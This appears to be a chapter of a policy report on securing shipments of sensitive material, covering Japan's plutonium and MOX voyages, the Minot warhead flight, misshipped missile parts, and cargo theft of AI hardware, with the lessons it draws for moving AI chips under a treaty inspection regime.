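A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. Reprocessing plants separate the plutonium and the leftover uranium from the waste, so that both can go into new fuel. Japan wanted to reprocess its used fuel to depend less on imported energy, but it had only a small plant. Its utilities therefore contracted to send about 2,900 tonnes of used fuel to Cogema in France and 4,100 tonnes to British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) in Britain, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japanese Waste and MOX Shipments From Europe*, an industry account. GAO counted 37,187 kg of American-origin plutonium that Japan sent to Europe between 1980 and 1994, presumably still inside the used fuel.

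The plutonium could return as plutonium oxide or as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which is plutonium mixed with depleted uranium and made into reactor-ready assemblies. A thief would have to separate the plutonium in MOX from the uranium before using it in a weapon. The World Nuclear Association considers even the pure oxide unsuitable for weapons because it came from power reactors, but GAO describes separated plutonium as weapons-usable. Shipments in either form have been large enough to count as Category I.

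### Consent that follows the material

American law allows exports of nuclear fuel only if the buyer promises not to reprocess it or send it abroad without American approval. The *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, which the United States and Japan signed in November 1987, extends this promise to any plutonium that a reactor makes from the fuel. The United States therefore keeps its right of approval whenever the material changes form or location, even if the agreement ends. If Japan broke the main terms, the United States could demand the material back, but would have to pay its market value.

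The United States had previously decided on each Japanese request separately, but an accompanying "Implementing Agreement" gave consent in advance for 30 years. Before each return of two kilograms or more of plutonium, Japan only has to notify Washington in writing, describe the security measures and state that they follow a set of guidelines called Annex 5. Smaller returns need individual American consent. This reverses the usual rule that smaller loads have fewer requirements, and it keeps shippers from avoiding the guidelines by splitting the cargo into small parcels.

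GAO (1988) concluded that the arrangement did not meet the requirements of American law. It argued that nobody could be confident that Japan's technical abilities, international inspections and relations between the two countries would still guarantee early warning of a diversion in 30 years. The United States could suspend its consent only in "the most extreme circumstances", and for no longer than necessary. The Departments of State and Energy argued that Japan would have to redirect key staff and acquire special equipment before it could build a bomb, and that this would give enough warning. GAO recommended that the agreement set out the terms but keep a fast approval step for each request. The agreement entered into force in 1988 with the advance consent intact.

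### The voyage of the *Akatsuki Maru*

Japan first planned to fly the plutonium home. It dropped this plan in 1987 because it had failed to develop a cask that would survive a crash, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, a Japanese state company, organised a sea voyage instead.

On 7 November 1992 the *Akatsuki Maru* left Cherbourg, France, with 1.7 tons of plutonium oxide. The *Shikishima*, a Japanese coast guard ship with 35 mm cannon and rapid-fire guns, escorted it, as the Los Angeles Times had reported beforehand in *Japan's Energy Future Linked to Risky Cargo*. *Sea Transport of Plutonium by the Akatsuki Maru* (Kubo, Matsushima and colleagues, 1995) describes the route round the Cape of Good Hope and through the Indian Ocean, the Tasman Sea and the Pacific. The ship sailed 30,000 km without stopping and reached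 Tokai, Japan, in just under two months.

Some newspapers reported the cargo as about one ton and others as 1.7 tons. The larger figure was probably the weight of the plutonium oxide, and the smaller one probably left out the oxygen and the plutonium-240, an isotope that makes the material harder to use in a weapon. Oxygen makes up about 12% of the oxide, which leaves 1.5 tons of plutonium. About 30% of that was plutonium-240, and the rest comes to just over a ton. Two accurate inventories of a chip shipment could differ just as much if one counted chips and the other counted H100-equivalents.

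Although the agreement required only a notification, six American agencies reviewed the transport plan before the United States issued a letter of cooperation. GAO reports that American officials also negotiated safety improvements and monitored the ship's position jointly with Japan. The United States therefore had more influence over the voyage than its narrow power to stop it suggests. Some American officials still worried about a terrorist attack. The United States spent very little on the monitoring because it deployed no equipment of its own. Japan supplied both ships and presumably paid most of the cost.

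### Two cargo ships that guard each other

Japan has since taken its plutonium back as MOX fuel, with a different kind of escort. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *MOX shipments to be escorted*, people in the industry generally thought a simpler escort would be enough because the plutonium in MOX is very difficult to separate. Pacific Nuclear Transport Limited (PNTL), a British company partly owned by French and Japanese nuclear firms, armed two of its own cargo ships.

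The *Pacific Teal* and the *Pacific Pintail* left Europe on 21 July 1999, escorting each other. Both carried fuel, with a total of 40 assemblies in seven casks, according to Areva's *Shipment of MOX fuel from Europe to Japan* (1999). Each ship had three 30 mm cannons, and 26 British police officers travelled with them to repel boarders.

This arrangement is cheaper than the one in 1992, because no ship has to sail halfway round the world only as a guard. Its weakness is that both ships carry plutonium. If attackers had boarded the *Pacific Teal*, the crew of the *Pacific Pintail* would have had to choose between helping and taking their own cargo out of danger, a choice the crew of the *Shikishima* would not have faced because their ship carried no plutonium.

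Critics doubted that the escort was strong enough. The Japan Times (1999) reported that the police had trained to defend British nuclear power plants and had no experience of operations at sea. Shaun Burnie of Greenpeace preferred that the fuel not be shipped, but wanted a separate armed vessel if it was. Members of the US Congress complained to the Secretary of State that sailing without such a vessel violated American agreements with Japan. Japan's Science and Technology Agency said that the US government had no objection. The Japanese government and the two utilities buying the fuel called the security adequate and dismissed fears of an attack by a North Korean vessel.

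The voyage passed without an attack, but that does not show whether the critics or the utilities were right. The critics had a good point about training, and the utilities did not answer it by saying that "every precaution has been taken".

### What the transport plan has to contain

The companies and the governments of Japan, Britain, France and the United States work out a transport plan before each MOX voyage, and regulators must approve it. The plan for the *Akatsuki Maru* covered travel arrangements, threats, security risks and contingencies. PNTL's *Pacific Grebe* (2021) lists the measures that the US–Japan agreement requires. These measures fit the pattern of detection, delay and response.

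| Purpose | Required measures |
|---|---|
| Avoiding an attack | A ship used only for this transport, a carefully chosen route and no scheduled port calls |
| Detection | An operations centre that monitors the ship's position and the state of the cargo, with several secure communication systems |
| Delay | Measures that make it hard to remove the cargo at sea |
| Response | Armed escorts who are independent of the crew, an armed escort vessel for the whole voyage and a contingency plan |

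The casks provide much of the delay against thieves. Each holds up to eight fuel assemblies and weighs almost 100 tonnes, so thieves in a small boat could not lift one. PNTL's newer ships also have reinforced hatch covers, double hulls, two independent engines and a backup for every essential system, which make an unplanned stop less likely. A few people can carry a chip server, so containers of servers would need strong locks. Stacking several heavy containers together would also make the inner ones hard to reach.

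Because the escorts are independent of the crew, the two groups can check each other. But they live together for weeks, and people who get to know each other that well may become less willing to report one another. On the 2025 voyage, for example, police and crew walked 23.6 million steps on deck and on exercise machines for a cancer charity, according to Nuclear Transport Solutions' *International nuclear shipment safely delivered* (2025).

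### Who controls the guns

In 1992 the guns were on a Japanese coast guard ship, so the Japanese government presumably had the authority to fire. The chain of command on the British ships is less clear. The armed escorts are not part of the crew, so the ship's captain probably does not command them. PNTL does not say whether the senior police officer may open fire without asking London.

In 1999 the British police had to give up their weapons 12 miles from the Japanese coast, where the Japanese coast guard took over, and were to get them back in international waters. Guards on an international chip flight would face the same problem on landing, so the receiving state's guards would need to be at the aircraft before the escorts disarmed.

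### How much the public learns

Japan refused to reveal the *Akatsuki Maru*'s route. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plutonium Ship to Steer Clear of Land* (1992), it promised only that the ship would stay 200 nautical miles from other countries, which ruled out the Panama and Suez canals and the Strait of Malacca. The secrecy had limited value because Greenpeace boats and planes pursued the ship for much of the voyage.

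The companies disclosed more in 1999. Before departure they announced the date, the ports, the ships and the number of casks, and they published the route a day after the ships left. PNTL still discloses voyages in much the same way. It announced the 2025 voyage in July without giving a date, and Nuclear Transport Solutions' *Mox fuel transport to Japan* (2025) gave the route only after the departure on 6 September.

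Publishing the route after departure gives coastal states some warning while leaving attackers little time to prepare at the port. This suits a two-month voyage, but a chip flight lasts hours, so its operators could give inspectors the full details in advance and withhold them from the public until the aircraft lands.

### Objections from states along the route

The Independent reported that scores of countries protested against the secrecy of the 1992 route. Japan's Science and Technology Agency received at least 20 foreign inquiries about safety before the ship sailed. Such rebukes were unusual for Japan. The voyage led to an official review of the country's plutonium programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nations Voice Concern On Japan's Nuclear Cargo*.

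Much of the dispute was about accidents. Consultants working for Greenpeace and another critic of the shipments found no substantive evidence that the casks would survive the worst credible accident at sea. In a 1996 briefing reprinted by the World Nuclear Association, BNFL responded to such concerns by saying that the casks had met strict standards for fire, impact and immersion, and that the solid material inside would not spread like an oil slick.

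BNFL also saw no special need to coordinate emergency plans with countries along the route, because its own experts were on standby around the clock. A coastal state would find this hard to accept, because those experts might need days to reach a burning ship in the South Pacific, and the nearest country's rescuers would probably arrive first, without a plan. A damaged ship might also have struggled to find a port, since in 1999 governments from South Africa to New Zealand said they would not let the ships dock.

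The two sides also disagreed about the law. BNFL overstated its case when it maintained that coastal states could not suspend the ships' right of passage, since the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a state temporarily close parts of its territorial waters for security reasons. The academic article *Sea shipment of Japanese plutonium under international law* argues that the 1992 voyage broke international law in several respects. It also examines liability for damage, which the reprinted text of BNFL's briefing does not mention.

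Servers are not radioactive, so states on the route would have less reason to fear an accident, but they might still object to armed foreigners in their ports or airports. The MIRI draft requires only the sending and receiving states to agree on the route with the inspectorate. It would be wise to also ask any country where an aircraft might need to land in an emergency.

### False records and a second voyage

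The 1999 voyage delivered all its fuel, but staff at BNFL's Sellafield plant had falsified quality-control measurements for some of it. BNFL admitted irregularities in its records after the shipment. None of the fuel had been loaded into a reactor by January 2001, according to Greenpeace's *Deadly plutonium shipment set to leave Europe this week*. The part meant for the Takahama power plant, containing 255 kg of plutonium, went back to Britain in 2002. It still needed an armed guard because the false measurements did not make the plutonium less useful to a thief.

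The police and the casks had protected the fuel, but nobody on the ships could have noticed the false measurements. Matching serial numbers at both ends of a chip shipment would also miss a fraud committed before departure. Inspectors should test a sample of servers before loading, because discovering the fraud on arrival might require a second guarded journey.

### The voyages since 1999

| Voyage | MOX assemblies | Plutonium |
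|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 40 | 465 kg, of which 255 kg later went back |
| 2001 | 30 | 205 kg |
| 2009 | 68 | 1,721 kg |
| 2010 | 32 | 1,353 kg |
| 2013 | 20 | 901 kg |
| 2017 | 16 | Not announced |
| 2021 | 16 | Not announced |
| 2022 | 16 | Not announced |
| 2025 | 32 | Not announced |

The figures up to 2013 come from the World Nuclear Association, except for the 40 assemblies in 1999, which Areva announced at the time. The Association lists 30 for that voyage.

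A typical voyage takes six to eight weeks, but the one in 2021 lasted ten, from 8 September to 17 November, according to Nuclear Transport Solutions' *MOX fuel transport arrives safely in Japan* (2021). The *Pacific Heron* and the *Pacific Egret* made the 2025 voyage, which ended at Takahama in November. Both ships carried officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the British police force for civilian nuclear sites. PNTL has not announced another MOX delivery to Japan since.

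In 1999 a BNFL spokesperson predicted a couple of shipments a year for ten years, according to edie's *Plutonium cargo sails as Greenpeace bank accounts are frozen*, but PNTL has made only nine in 26 years. The first two ships had room for 50 casks and carried seven. An escort costs about the same whether the holds are full or nearly empty, so small, infrequent loads make each cask expensive to protect.

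PNTL's fleet has made more than 180 nuclear shipments without an accident that released radioactivity. This record is good evidence of safe seamanship but weaker evidence of security, because most of those shipments were of used fuel or waste, which is much harder to steal and use than fresh MOX.

The same kind of escort has also protected plutonium leaving Japan. On 22 March 2016 the *Pacific Egret* left Tokai for the United States with 331 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, accompanied by the armed *Pacific Heron*. Japan had used the plutonium for research and promised in 2014 to give it up. According to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2016), it was enough for about 40 bombs. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency refused to confirm the shipment, so the public learned less about it than about a typical MOX voyage.

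The 331 kg was less than 1% of Japan's plutonium. Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium leaves Japan for the USA* put the total at 47.8 tonnes, of which 37 tonnes were still in Britain and France. Most of the plutonium that Japan had sent to Europe for recycling had therefore not been returned decades later. States that send chips abroad for safekeeping might reasonably want a fixed return date.

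In 2026 PNTL's operator and the Civil Nuclear Constabulary helped move 1.7 tonnes of uranium from Japan to the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *USA and Japan mark historic HALEU shipment*. That uranium was enriched to less than 20%, so it could not be Category I cargo.

### A supplier's consent to chip shipments

A state that exports AI chips could attach a condition like the American one to each sale. Before sending the chips to another country, the buyer would have to show that the journey met agreed security standards. This would let the supplier set terms even for routes outside its territory. The condition would need to cover servers and racks built from the chips, just as the American right covers plutonium made from the original uranium.

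The MIRI draft requires approval of every transfer, which could cause long queues during consolidation. Advance consent would be faster, because carriers that met a published standard could ship after sending a notice, and only unusual routes or cargoes would need individual approval. GAO's objection to a 30-year consent applies even more strongly to chips, because their capabilities change within a few years. The consent should therefore expire after a year or two unless both sides renew it.

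Sea transport is a poor model for new chips because it is slow. If a chip is useful for five years, a ten-week voyage uses up about 4% of its working life. For 800 H100s at $30,000 each, this is a loss of roughly $900,000, not including the cost of the ship and guards. Aircraft would usually make more sense, although a ship might be acceptable for older chips on their way to storage or destruction. Mutual escort could work on the road, with two loaded trucks travelling together and guards in both, provided that everyone knew in advance whether the second truck should stop or drive on if someone attacked the first.

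The American right to approve the transport plan has force because Japan wanted American fuel and good relations with Washington. Such a right would work much less well against a state that makes its own chips, or against the supplier itself. The United States could set terms for H100s in Japan, but no foreign supplier would have the same leverage over H100s in Texas or Chinese-made chips in China. For those shipments, the American and Chinese governments would both have to give an international inspectorate the power to approve the transport plan.

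## Nuclear weapons and parts that were moved by mistake

Guards can protect a container well without knowing what is inside. In 2006 a military warehouse mistakenly sent parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan as helicopter batteries. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear warheads across the country while its crew believed the missiles on board were unarmed. In 2017 thieves took small samples of plutonium and caesium from a rental car. No attacker had to defeat a guard force in any of these cases. They also differ from the misconduct by OST agents because the people handling the cargo had permission to do so.

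### From Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the US Air Force was retiring a type of nuclear cruise missile. Staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota removed the warheads, and B-52 bombers then flew the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each bomber carried two pylons, which are frames that attach under the wings, with six missiles on each pylon. The Air Force chose to fly the missiles because it would take eight months, compared with 24 by road, and save $1.6 million. A missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without.

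The Air Force's own inquiry, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (Raaberg, 2007), traced the error to the schedule. The original plan listed two pylons for a flight on 30 August. Supervisors later replaced one with a third pylon, which staff prepared for the flight, but the supervisors' meeting slides still listed the original pair. The following week the mistake carried over from the slides to the base's printed schedule and a whiteboard, so a team went to collect a pylon that still held six warheads.

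Several people could still have stopped the move. The list below combines Raaberg's findings with those in the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) and the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The Board is a group of independent advisers to the Pentagon.

| When | What should have happened | Who failed to do it | What happened instead |
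|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August, 8:49 to 9:12 | Shine a flashlight into a small window on every missile and read the payload label | The team that opened the storage building | The team removed the pylon after about 22 minutes, too soon to have checked all five in the building |
| Same time | Notice that the pylon lacked the signs marking it as ready for the flight | The same team | Nobody reacted, although the other pylon had a sign on each side |
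| Same time | Confirm the payload before connecting the trailer | The tow driver | The driver connected it without a check |
| Same morning | Follow up a warning that the maintenance section had not prepared this pylon | The deputy head of the handling section | He consulted another schedule and the whiteboard, and let the move continue |
| About 9:25 | Look up the pylon in a tracking database | The munitions control centre | The controller approved the move without looking |
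| At the aircraft | Confirm the payload before accepting the missiles | The aircraft's crew chief | The crew chief accepted them unchecked |
| 30 August, before take-off | Check all 12 missiles | The bomber's radar navigator | The navigator checked one, on the correctly prepared pylon |
| Before take-off | Make sure of the navigator's check and record it | The aircraft commander | The commander did neither |

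The bomber took off at 8:40 and landed at Barksdale at 11:23, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007). It then stood on the ramp for nine hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports. The warheads had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone noticing when a crew at Barksdale followed the procedure that evening, found them and raised the alarm.

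The weapons never left the hands of Air Force personnel, as the Air Force stressed, but the bomber spent the night at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require, because nobody knew it was carrying any. The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have dropped them to save weight, without knowing that they were dropping nuclear warheads.

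### Why so many checks failed together

Several checks are much safer than one only if people carry them out independently. Suppose each of four groups would miss a wrong payload one time in ten. If all four look for themselves, they will all miss it one time in 10,000. If the last three assume the first group has looked, the error gets through one time in ten. Raaberg summarized the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification".

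The Defense Science Board found that crews had weakened the procedures over several years to save time. The initial check of a storage building should take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work starts, but crews had begun connecting trailers during the check. A sheet of paper had replaced the signs on several sides of a pylon and the orange cones around it. Some staff did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

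The Air Force had also dropped a rule requiring each group that took over bomber weapons to sign for them by serial number. It kept the rule for long-range missile warheads because they regularly left the base, while bomber weapons normally moved only within the base for exercises. Nobody restored the rule for bomber weapons when flights between bases began.

Investigators disagreed about how widespread the problem was. At the press briefing, the Air Force called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of people. Raaberg saw no clear warning in past inspections of Minot. However, a two-person crew there had failed a surprise test of these procedures in June 2007, and one of the two did the same job on the day of the error.

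The board instead described a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. In 1990 generals and senior civilians worked mainly on nuclear weapons, but by 2007 the most senior people doing so were colonels and mid-level officials. B-52 crews and weapons handlers estimated they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA*, flying staff told investigators they were only ferrying "carcasses".

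The board's explanation is more convincing. Raaberg estimated to the Senate that about 25 people from two bases had failed to do something they should have done. The shortcuts also began before the incident, and inspectors had not caught them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who led the board's review, told senators the scope of inspections had become "too thin".

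### Missile parts recorded as batteries

While the Air Force was investigating the flight, four nose-cone assemblies for its nuclear missiles were in a Taiwanese military depot. They were made for the Minuteman III, a land-based long-range missile. The assemblies were classified but contained no nuclear material.

In March 2005 an Air Force base in Wyoming sent the missile assemblies to a Defense Logistics Agency warehouse in Utah, according to Randolph's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*. The agency manages supplies for all the armed services. *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008) found that contract staff at the warehouse accepted containers without the required stock number and did not open them to check the contents. Errors like these led the warehouse to record the assemblies as helicopter batteries and keep them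 in an unclassified area.

Taiwan ordered four such batteries in June 2006, and the warehouse shipped the containers on 1 August. Three reached Taiwan in October and one in November. Taiwan complained that it had received the wrong goods. The logistics agency received a formal report in January 2007, but the US Army office handling the sale did not follow it up until June. The agency then authorised disposal of the goods without finding out what they were.

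American officials thought the dispute was about "different sorts of batteries", according to one official quoted in Dawn's *US n missile fuses sent to Taiwan by mistake*. They recovered the fuse assemblies on 21 March 2008, after Taiwan had held them for about 17 months.

Quarterly inventory checks had never shown anything missing, according to The New York Sun's *Delivery of Missile Fuses to Taiwan Triggers Alarm*. Donald's findings help explain why. The Air Force did not know exactly how many of these assemblies it should have, because its records of manufacture, use and disposal were incomplete. Staff at the warehouse and three missile bases also stored items in packaging whose labels did not match the contents. Investigators later found a fifth assembly, recorded as another kind of battery, that had reached the warehouse by a similar route about a year after the other four.

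Responsibility was so divided that nobody had to fix this. The Air Force and the logistics agency both relied on the ordinary supply system and had no separate way of tracking sensitive parts. Four commands disagreed about which of them was responsible for keeping the missiles in working order. Since 2002, auditors had repeatedly reported unopened containers and missing discrepancy reports. Two units that supported the missiles told Donald's team that they had never received a report on the Minot flight.

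### Reforms and later reviews

After the Minot flight, the Air Force counted all its nuclear weapons and found no other discrepancies. It removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed serial-number checks at every change of custody and storing armed and unarmed missiles in separate buildings. The U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) was milder and judged nuclear safety and security sound but in need of strengthening. By February 2008, the three inquiries had produced 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had carried out nearly a quarter of them.

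Minot's bomber wing regained its nuclear certification in March 2008. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the wing received unsatisfactory grades that May for security failures during mock attacks.

The discovery in Taiwan led the Secretary of Defense to order a physical count, by serial number, of all nuclear weapons and related parts. The Air Force took administrative action against 15 officers, according to its *Air Force takes action against officers for Donald Report Deficiencies*. Donald also recommended a single authority for the service's nuclear weapons. In August 2009 the Air Force set up Global Strike Command, which brought its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under one command.

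The board reviewed progress in 2011. According to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, it found improvement but also serious remaining problems, and it recommended fewer inspections. Welch's earlier criticism was about how little each inspection covered, so the recommendation does not contradict it. One inspection that follows a weapon from storage to the aircraft would probably reveal more than several that each cover a single step.

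### The samples stolen in San Antonio

In March 2017 two specialists from the Idaho National Laboratory drove to San Antonio, Texas, to collect radioactive material from a research institute. They brought radiation detectors to identify the material, and small samples of plutonium and caesium to calibrate the detectors. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2018), a non-profit news organisation, they left the detectors and samples on the back seat of their rental car overnight in a hotel car park. By morning someone had smashed the car's window and stolen them.

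KENS 5, a local television station, reported that two cases were missing, one with six meters and the other with two counters and the samples. The police found no usable fingerprints, video or witnesses. One of the specialists told them that the amount of plutonium was neither important nor dangerous, and they closed the investigation. More than a year later, nobody had found the samples.

The amount was far too small for a bomb. The Department of Energy described it as much less radioactive than a smoke detector, according to Public News Service (2018). The hotel car park was still a poor place to park. The laboratory called it secure, with high walls on two sides and patrolling guards, but police recorded 87 thefts at the hotel and its car park in 2016 and 2017.

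Neither the police nor the FBI announced the theft, and the laboratory would not say whether the staff had faced any consequences. The department gave the laboratory's contractor an "A" for the year and 97% of its available bonus. By contrast, the regulator of civilian nuclear material fined Idaho State University $8,500 over a small piece of plutonium that the university had borrowed from the same laboratory and lost. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the university took years to report its loss, while the laboratory reported the theft properly. After the story appeared, the local member of Congress asked the Energy Secretary why nobody had told the public.

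### What a check at handover can and cannot do

The Minot flight is strong evidence that people need to identify cargo at each handover. The crew at Barksdale found the warheads by doing the check that their colleagues at Minot had skipped. However, an independent receiver does not guarantee a thorough check, because the navigator who checked only one missile also came from Barksdale.

The recipients in Taiwan noticed that the goods were wrong, but their complaint achieved little for more than a year because the officials who received it trusted their own records. A check therefore needs both a reliable inventory and someone who is required to stop the shipment or investigate when the cargo does not match it.

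The San Antonio theft had a different cause. The specialists knew what was in the cases, and keeping the cases in a locked room would have helped more than checking their contents again. Inspectors of AI chips would also travel with test equipment, seals and lists of serial numbers, which would need protection. Identifying the cargo also does not establish who is collecting it, and impostors obtain commercial shipments when nobody verifies this.

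Misidentifying an item can also leave it without the security it needs. The warheads had no extra protection at Minot because the missiles carrying them were recorded as unarmed, and the nose cones were in unclassified storage because they were recorded as batteries. If an owner recorded a rack of AI chips as ordinary office servers, the rack could leave the building with no armed escort, no observer and no notice to the inspectorate.

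### Sealed servers with missing chips

Suppose a truck is due to carry 25 servers with eight H100s each, or 200 chips. Before anyone seals the crates, staff at the sending site remove two chips from each of 12 servers. The guards protect the truck for the whole trip, the seals arrive intact and all 25 server numbers match the list. The receiving site records 200 chips but has only 176. The missing 24 would be enough for a covered cluster under the MIRI draft.

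The chance of detecting the loss by opening a few servers depends on how the missing chips are spread across them. If inspectors open three servers at random, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one with chips missing. If the staff had instead taken all eight chips from each of three servers, the chance would be only 33%, and inspectors would have to open 13 servers to raise it to 90%. For a load this small, they might as well check every server.

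The serial-number checks at departure and arrival should cover each chip, not just each server, and the first check should happen immediately before sealing. If a shipment that should contain 200 chips arrives with 176, a first count of 176 means the missing chips disappeared before the journey, while a first count of 200 means they disappeared on the way. In the second case, the signatures at each handover show who was responsible for them. The form should have blank spaces for the numbers instead of boxes to tick, since an inspector can tick a box without looking inside. Inspectors would also need to compare the first count with manufacturers' sales records, as with any declared inventory.

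## Commercial cargo security and the theft of AI hardware

AI hardware normally travels as commercial freight, and the companies that ship it must arrange its protection. In 2025 and 2026, thieves in the western United States stole several loads of electronics worth more than $10 million each. In some of these thefts, a company handed the cargo to the thieves, so they did not need to break into a truck.

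### Who drives the truck

A company that sends servers to a data centre often doesn't own the truck. It may hire a carrier directly or go through a freight broker, a firm that finds carriers but doesn't move freight itself. The carrier may then subcontract the job to a smaller carrier, so the driver who collects the servers may work for a company the sender has never dealt with. OST, by contrast, employs its own agents and checks them every year.

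Brokers often look for carriers on load boards, websites that list loads needing a truck. The listings do not name the goods, but Fortune (2015) reported that thieves could guess which loads were valuable from requirements such as high insurance or a team of two drivers. A sender can avoid this by offering the load only to carriers it has already vetted, though it may then have to pay more or wait longer.

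Security also tends not to match the value of the cargo. Verisk, an insurance data company, runs CargoNet, which collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) notes that computer and networking equipment worth several million dollars frequently travels as conventional dry freight, in the same kind of trailer and with the same protection as much cheaper goods. The equipment is also compact, so a dispatcher who plans by weight or floor space could easily treat a valuable cargo as a small job. Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million that disappeared after leaving Oakland in August 2026 took up six pallets, while a full-size American trailer holds about 26.

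### What each security measure does

The best-known standards for valuable freight come from the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry group of manufacturers, carriers and security firms. TAPA publishes separate requirements for warehouses, trucks and parking sites. Warehouses can qualify at level A, B or C and trucks at level 1, 2 or 3, with A and 1 the strictest. Independent auditors certify the higher levels, while a company may assess itself for the lowest. The standards are voluntary, so a sender has to specify the level it wants in the contract. The contract should also forbid subcontracting without the sender's consent, since a carrier's certificate offers little protection if an uncertified company drives the load.

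| Measure | What it mainly stops | Main weakness | What it adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-sided trailer with strong locks | Quick theft from a stopped truck | Useless if the driver is a thief | Equipment that lasts for many journeys |
| Tracking devices | Long delays before anyone notices a loss | Thieves can remove, jam or deceive them | The devices and staff to monitor them |
| Two-driver team | Theft during overnight stops | Both drivers may be dishonest | A second driver's pay |
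| Secure parking | Theft from a parked truck | It may be far from the route | A fee and perhaps a detour |
| Escort car | Attacks by outsiders | It can lose contact with the truck | Another vehicle and its crew |
| Identity checks at pickup | Impostors | They miss changes made after pickup | Staff time and some delay |
| Insurance | Financial loss for the owner | It doesn't bring the cargo back | A premium, plus part of any loss |

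Carriers and security firms usually negotiate prices privately, and the prices depend on the route, the cargo and the urgency. No reliable public price list exists for escort cars, driver teams or secure parking, so the last column lists the items a buyer would have to pay for, without amounts.

Hiring a second driver often makes sense because most thieves strike when a truck is stopped. *Finding the Best Defense to Protect Against Cargo Theft* (Wells, 2026) quotes Scott Cornell, a cargo theft specialist in the insurance industry, repeating the trade's old saying that "freight at rest is freight at risk". The drive from Oakland to Fort Worth, Texas, is roughly 1,700 miles, or about 31 hours at 55 miles per hour. U.S. rules let a driver spend at most 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour break, so one driver would need two long stops, which two drivers could avoid by taking turns.

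Trackers speed up detection, the first step in stopping a theft, but most rely on GPS. Jamming makes a tracker lose its position, which should alert the people monitoring it. False GPS signals are worse because they make the tracker report the wrong position, and the journey may look normal. According to ORNL, the US government laboratory at Oak Ridge, international criminal networks have used such signals to steal loaded long-haul trucks. Some thieves avoid the tracker by taking single pallets and leaving the truck behind. Trackers hidden inside several crates would be harder to defeat than one on the trailer.

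As losses have grown, some insurers have raised their rates and deductibles (the part of a loss the customer must bear) or excluded theft from their policies, according to Wells. Policies also have limits, and one that pays at most $1 million would cover less than a tenth of the value of the load that left Oakland. Even full compensation would be of little use to a treaty inspectorate, which needs to know where the chips are.

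### Fewer thefts, larger losses

CargoNet counted 677 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier, but its loss estimate more than doubled. The nine-month figures in Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) show the same pattern.

| CargoNet figures, United States and Canada | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, April to June | About 915 | 677 | −26% |
| Estimated losses, April to June | $135.7 million | $304.6 million | +124% |
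| Incidents, January to September | 2,755 | 2,072 | −25% |
| Estimated losses, January to September | About $517 million | $718.9 million | +39% |

The average loss per incident in the second quarter tripled, from about $150,000 to $450,000. Losses in the first nine months of 2026 almost equalled those for all of 2025. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) reported that the 2025 losses were 60% higher than those in 2024.

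The rise in losses is better established than the fall in incidents. Overhaul, a company that monitors freight for its customers, counted 605 thefts in the United States alone in the second quarter, only 5% fewer than a year earlier, according to CCJ's *Overhaul ranks cargo theft high risk in the second half of 2026*. Overhaul and Verisk gather reports from different sources, and neither counts thefts that victims don't report. But Verisk says that a few multimillion-dollar thefts strongly influenced the average loss.

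AI hardware accounts for few of the incidents. Of the 547 incidents in the third quarter, 94 were thefts of food and drink and only 20 were thefts of computers and accessories. But 19 thefts were worth $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier, and many of these involved expensive electronics or data-centre materials.

There is no single count of stolen AI equipment. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* that Overhaul has recorded losses of more than $150 million since it began keeping track. In October 2026, NBC News put the value of data-centre equipment stolen in transit since June at more than $100 million. According to *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the NBC investigation, thieves took equipment worth $38 million in one incident in Reno, Nevada, and $13 million near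 the Mojave Desert.

Both totals include equipment other than chips. In April, for example, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical cables and 96 switch modules on their way from Mississippi to Texas, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026). Such parts connect servers, and a large cluster does not work without them, so their theft could delay the opening of a consolidation site even if every chip arrived safely.

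Thieves do not always know what they are taking. In September 2026, thieves stole two trailers, one with Nvidia's name on it, from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company in Fremont, California. Each contained about 20,000 pounds of sand, which PlusAI uses to simulate a normal load in road tests. The thieves broke the trailers open and abandoned them. Police recovered them the same day because a friend of a PlusAI executive happened to notice them outside an office. Unmarked trailers would attract less attention, but they would not help against thieves with inside information.

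A consolidation programme would put many valuable loads on the road. A cluster of 200 H100s, which the MIRI timetable would move by truck, cost about $6 million at 2025 prices. A treaty might also make stolen chips more valuable, because people who wanted an undeclared cluster could no longer buy one. Today's theft figures could therefore understate the risk to the convoys.

### How impostors collect freight

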